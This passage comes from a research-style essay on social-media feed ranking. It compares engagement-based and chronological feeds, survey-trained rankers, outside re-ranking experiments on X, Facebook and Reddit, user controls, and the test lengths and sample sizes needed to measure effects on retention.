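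The model contains no data, and it treats the reflective self's wishes as the user's real ones. Someone who thinks an hour of silly videos was time well spent might object. Temptation also isn't always bad, because in another of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples the more tempting posts are also more valuable, and users benefit most from a moderate level of temptation. The researchers suggest that companies ask people how long they meant to stay. In the table, a user of the very tempting feed wanted to spend five minutes but spent 14.

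### Results that changed sign

Companies have some evidence on how use changes over months. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms. Nearly all its evidence is company data from official posts, leaked documents and the recollections of participants from unnamed companies. Outsiders can't check most of these results, and companies choose which ones to announce.

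Cunningham and colleagues agree with the platforms that ranking by predicted engagement retains more users than ordering posts by time. Several platforms have kept groups of users on chronological feeds for months or years, and those users had substantially lower retention. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) had earlier given this difference as the reason platforms rank by engagement. But the ranked feeds in these comparisons also used many other signals, so engagement can't account for all of the difference.

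Adding other signals can raise retention further. One such signal is a quality score, which rates a post on something like clickbait, regardless of who is looking at it. Workshop participants generally believed that many such scores increase long-term retention, even though they lower engagement at first.

Facebook saw a similar pattern with notifications. In *Analytics at Meta* (2023), company staff describe an experiment in which some users received only the few notifications that Facebook predicted they would rate most highly. These users visited less at first, but the team suspected that more satisfied people would eventually use Facebook more, so it kept the experiment running for a year.

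| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube began ranking by watch time as well as clicks (2012) | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook took some quality scores out of a test group's ranking | Views were up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
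| Facebook sent a test group only a few notifications | Use fell | Use was higher after a year |

In each case, a company that trusted the early figure would have made the wrong choice for its own business. These are probably the more striking cases, since people are less likely to write about a change that looks good in the first month and still looks good a year later. The notification team's summary also gave the direction of the final gain but not its size. Still, Meta (2022) reports a compatible result from Instagram, which began sending notifications mainly when they would change what the person did. It sent substantially fewer, and engagement did not decline.

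Retention is a better guide than time spent to whether a feed benefits its users, but it doesn't show how much. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people keep coming back as long as the benefit is above zero, so a feed worth 1 and a feed worth 15 would both retain their users.

### Training a feed on survey answers

Platforms can also ask people about individual posts and train the ranking on the answers, as five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did. Predictions of these answers are rough. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation in the answers.

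Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses survey answers to rank short videos. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict the answer from the main ranking model's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like, and some new information about the viewer and the video. Facebook modestly boosts videos with a high predicted answer and demotes those with a low one.

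Of the videos that Meta's older rules marked as a good match for a user's interests, only 48.3% were, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says retention also improved, but does not say by how much or how long the test ran.

These are also company data, and the survey results are partly circular, because Meta judged the model by the question it had trained the model to predict. The question also can't detect the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. The fortieth video about vintage motorbikes at two in the morning may match a viewer's interests perfectly, even if the viewer would rather not be watching at all. To find that out, Facebook would have to ask about the whole visit rather than a single video.

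Surveys may nevertheless be the most direct way for a company to bring its objective closer to what its users want. Other video services are trying them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes one that treats questionnaire answers as scarce but more trustworthy than clicks. In Milli and colleagues' Twitter study, ranking by stated preference produced a feed with less anger.

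### Re-ranking X without the company

Researchers outside the platforms have also changed what a feed promotes, using browser extensions that rearrange posts before the user sees them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A language model flagged political posts that contained at least four of eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving these posts far down some people's feeds and adding more of them to others'.

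People who saw fewer of the hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their comparison group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. In surveys within the feed, the first group also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, out of 100. When the researchers asked about emotions again after the experiment, they found no significant difference.

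Reducing hostile posts had a small effect on use. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in time spent, sessions or likes. According to ScienceBlog, the published study found that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts overall, but liked a slightly higher share of what they saw.

Most participants (74.2%) noticed no effect on their experience, although they knew that the researchers would alter their feeds, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. The experiment comes close to separating the two explanations of why control helps, the change in the feed and the feeling of control, because participants' anger fell without any feeling of control. Piccardi and colleagues did not ask whether people disliked X's algorithm any less.

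Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment around a US election in which an engagement-based feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the vote and nearly 80% more after it. A third feed, which the researchers made more diverse, exposed people to less toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform about as much.

### Five alternative rankings for six months

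*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and much longer experiment, which altered the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. The researchers analysed data from 9,386 people, whom they had randomly assigned to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one of them also moved insults and outrage down. The third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. The fourth showed people posts that contradict stereotypes about the parties, and the fifth added news from 95 outlets.

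Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points out of 100. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Stray and colleagues infer that platforms have not always found the ranking that is best for their business, so a better feed need not hurt that business.

Taken together, the five rankings made people's reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, and did not change their wellbeing. The decline in experience came mainly from the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes, both of which brought in material from accounts people did not follow. The ranking that moved insults and outrage down reduced polarisation without significantly worsening people's experience.

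These results bear on the problem of mismatched objectives because the researchers chose their own objectives. They wanted users to be less polarised and better informed, and some participants evidently disliked the changes made to that end. Someone who resents Facebook for filling the feed with what Facebook wants might resent a university for doing the same. Jonathan Stray's later project, MySky, partly addresses this objection by letting users turn down its constructiveness setting.

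Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, barely half kept it for a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that people were more likely to leave with the alternative feeds than with the ordinary ones. The extension could not change what people saw on their phones, where most social media use takes place.

### Changing the objective or handing over the controls

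Changing the ranking objective affects every user, whereas few people use controls. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of users touch any ranking control other than following accounts. One platform had raised use as much as tenfold through changes such as putting the control on every item. Cunningham and colleagues also quote a 2021 Meta document about hiding like counts. When people had to turn the setting on themselves, 0.72% did so, but when Meta turned it on for them, 35% left it on.

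If 3% of users adopt a control that raises their satisfaction by 0.5 points on a five-point scale, average satisfaction across all users rises by 0.015 points. A better recommendation objective that raised everyone's satisfaction by 0.02 points would do more good in total, but each person in the 3% would gain 25 times as much from the control as from the new objective. Those people are probably the ones who disliked the feed most.

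Feedback from controls can also improve the ranking objective for everyone, even when few people use the controls. Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when it trained a model on such signals, including clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used the model in ranking, more people said that posts were worth their time (up 3.3%), and "viral inflammatory" content fell by 8–10%.

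An algorithm that served users better would still not satisfy the #RIPInstagram protesters, whose complaint was largely about who decides what they see. A company can also reverse a change to its algorithm's objective without telling anyone, which is harder to do with a switch that people are used to.

Explanations don't change what a recommender system optimizes for, though they might shame a company into changing that objective. The workshop found no strong evidence that transparency affects retention. One platform reported that telling people which of their contacts had clicked on something increased retention and engagement, but it credited the social appeal of the message. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people stay because they understand the ranking.

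### How long a test has to run

Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before launch, which would have been too short to catch any of the reversals in the earlier table. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. The case of YouTube's tabloid videos fits that estimate, but the notification experiment took up to a year to show a gain. Three months therefore looks like the minimum for a retention test, and a year is safer. Platforms already run tests of six to twelve months in which they withhold new features from a comparison group.

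A long test also needs enough people. Suppose 80% of users are still active after a year, and a remedy raises this to 85%. By the usual formula, a researcher needs about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the remedy raises it only to 81%, the researcher needs about 25,000 in each.

Controls are even harder to test because so few people use them. If 2% of users adopt a new control and it raises their retention by five percentage points, average retention rises by 0.1 points. Detecting that increase takes about 2.5 million people in each group, so only a large platform could run the test.

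| Remedy | Public evidence on retention from a comparison group |
|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Companies' own tests over months or years found lower retention |
| Changing what the feed optimises | Company tests of up to two years found gains from quality scores; the independent six-month test measured minutes |
| Training on dislikes and skips | Company tests found small gains in the number of active users |
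| Opting out of personalisation | No known test; Alibaba's experiment measured clicks and purchases |
| Sliders, topic lists, written instructions | No known test |
| Choice among algorithms | No known test; MovieLens followed people for five months but gave everyone the menu |
| Explanations | One unnamed platform's report about social explanations, without figures |

The chronological feed thus has the longest record and the worst result, but only among people whom companies assigned to it.

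Meta may be the first to have good evidence on whether topic lists improve retention. Instagram extended Your Algorithm to its main feed in June 2026. If Meta withheld the feature from a random group of users for the usual six to twelve months, it will know by mid-2027 whether users who had it were more likely to keep using Instagram.
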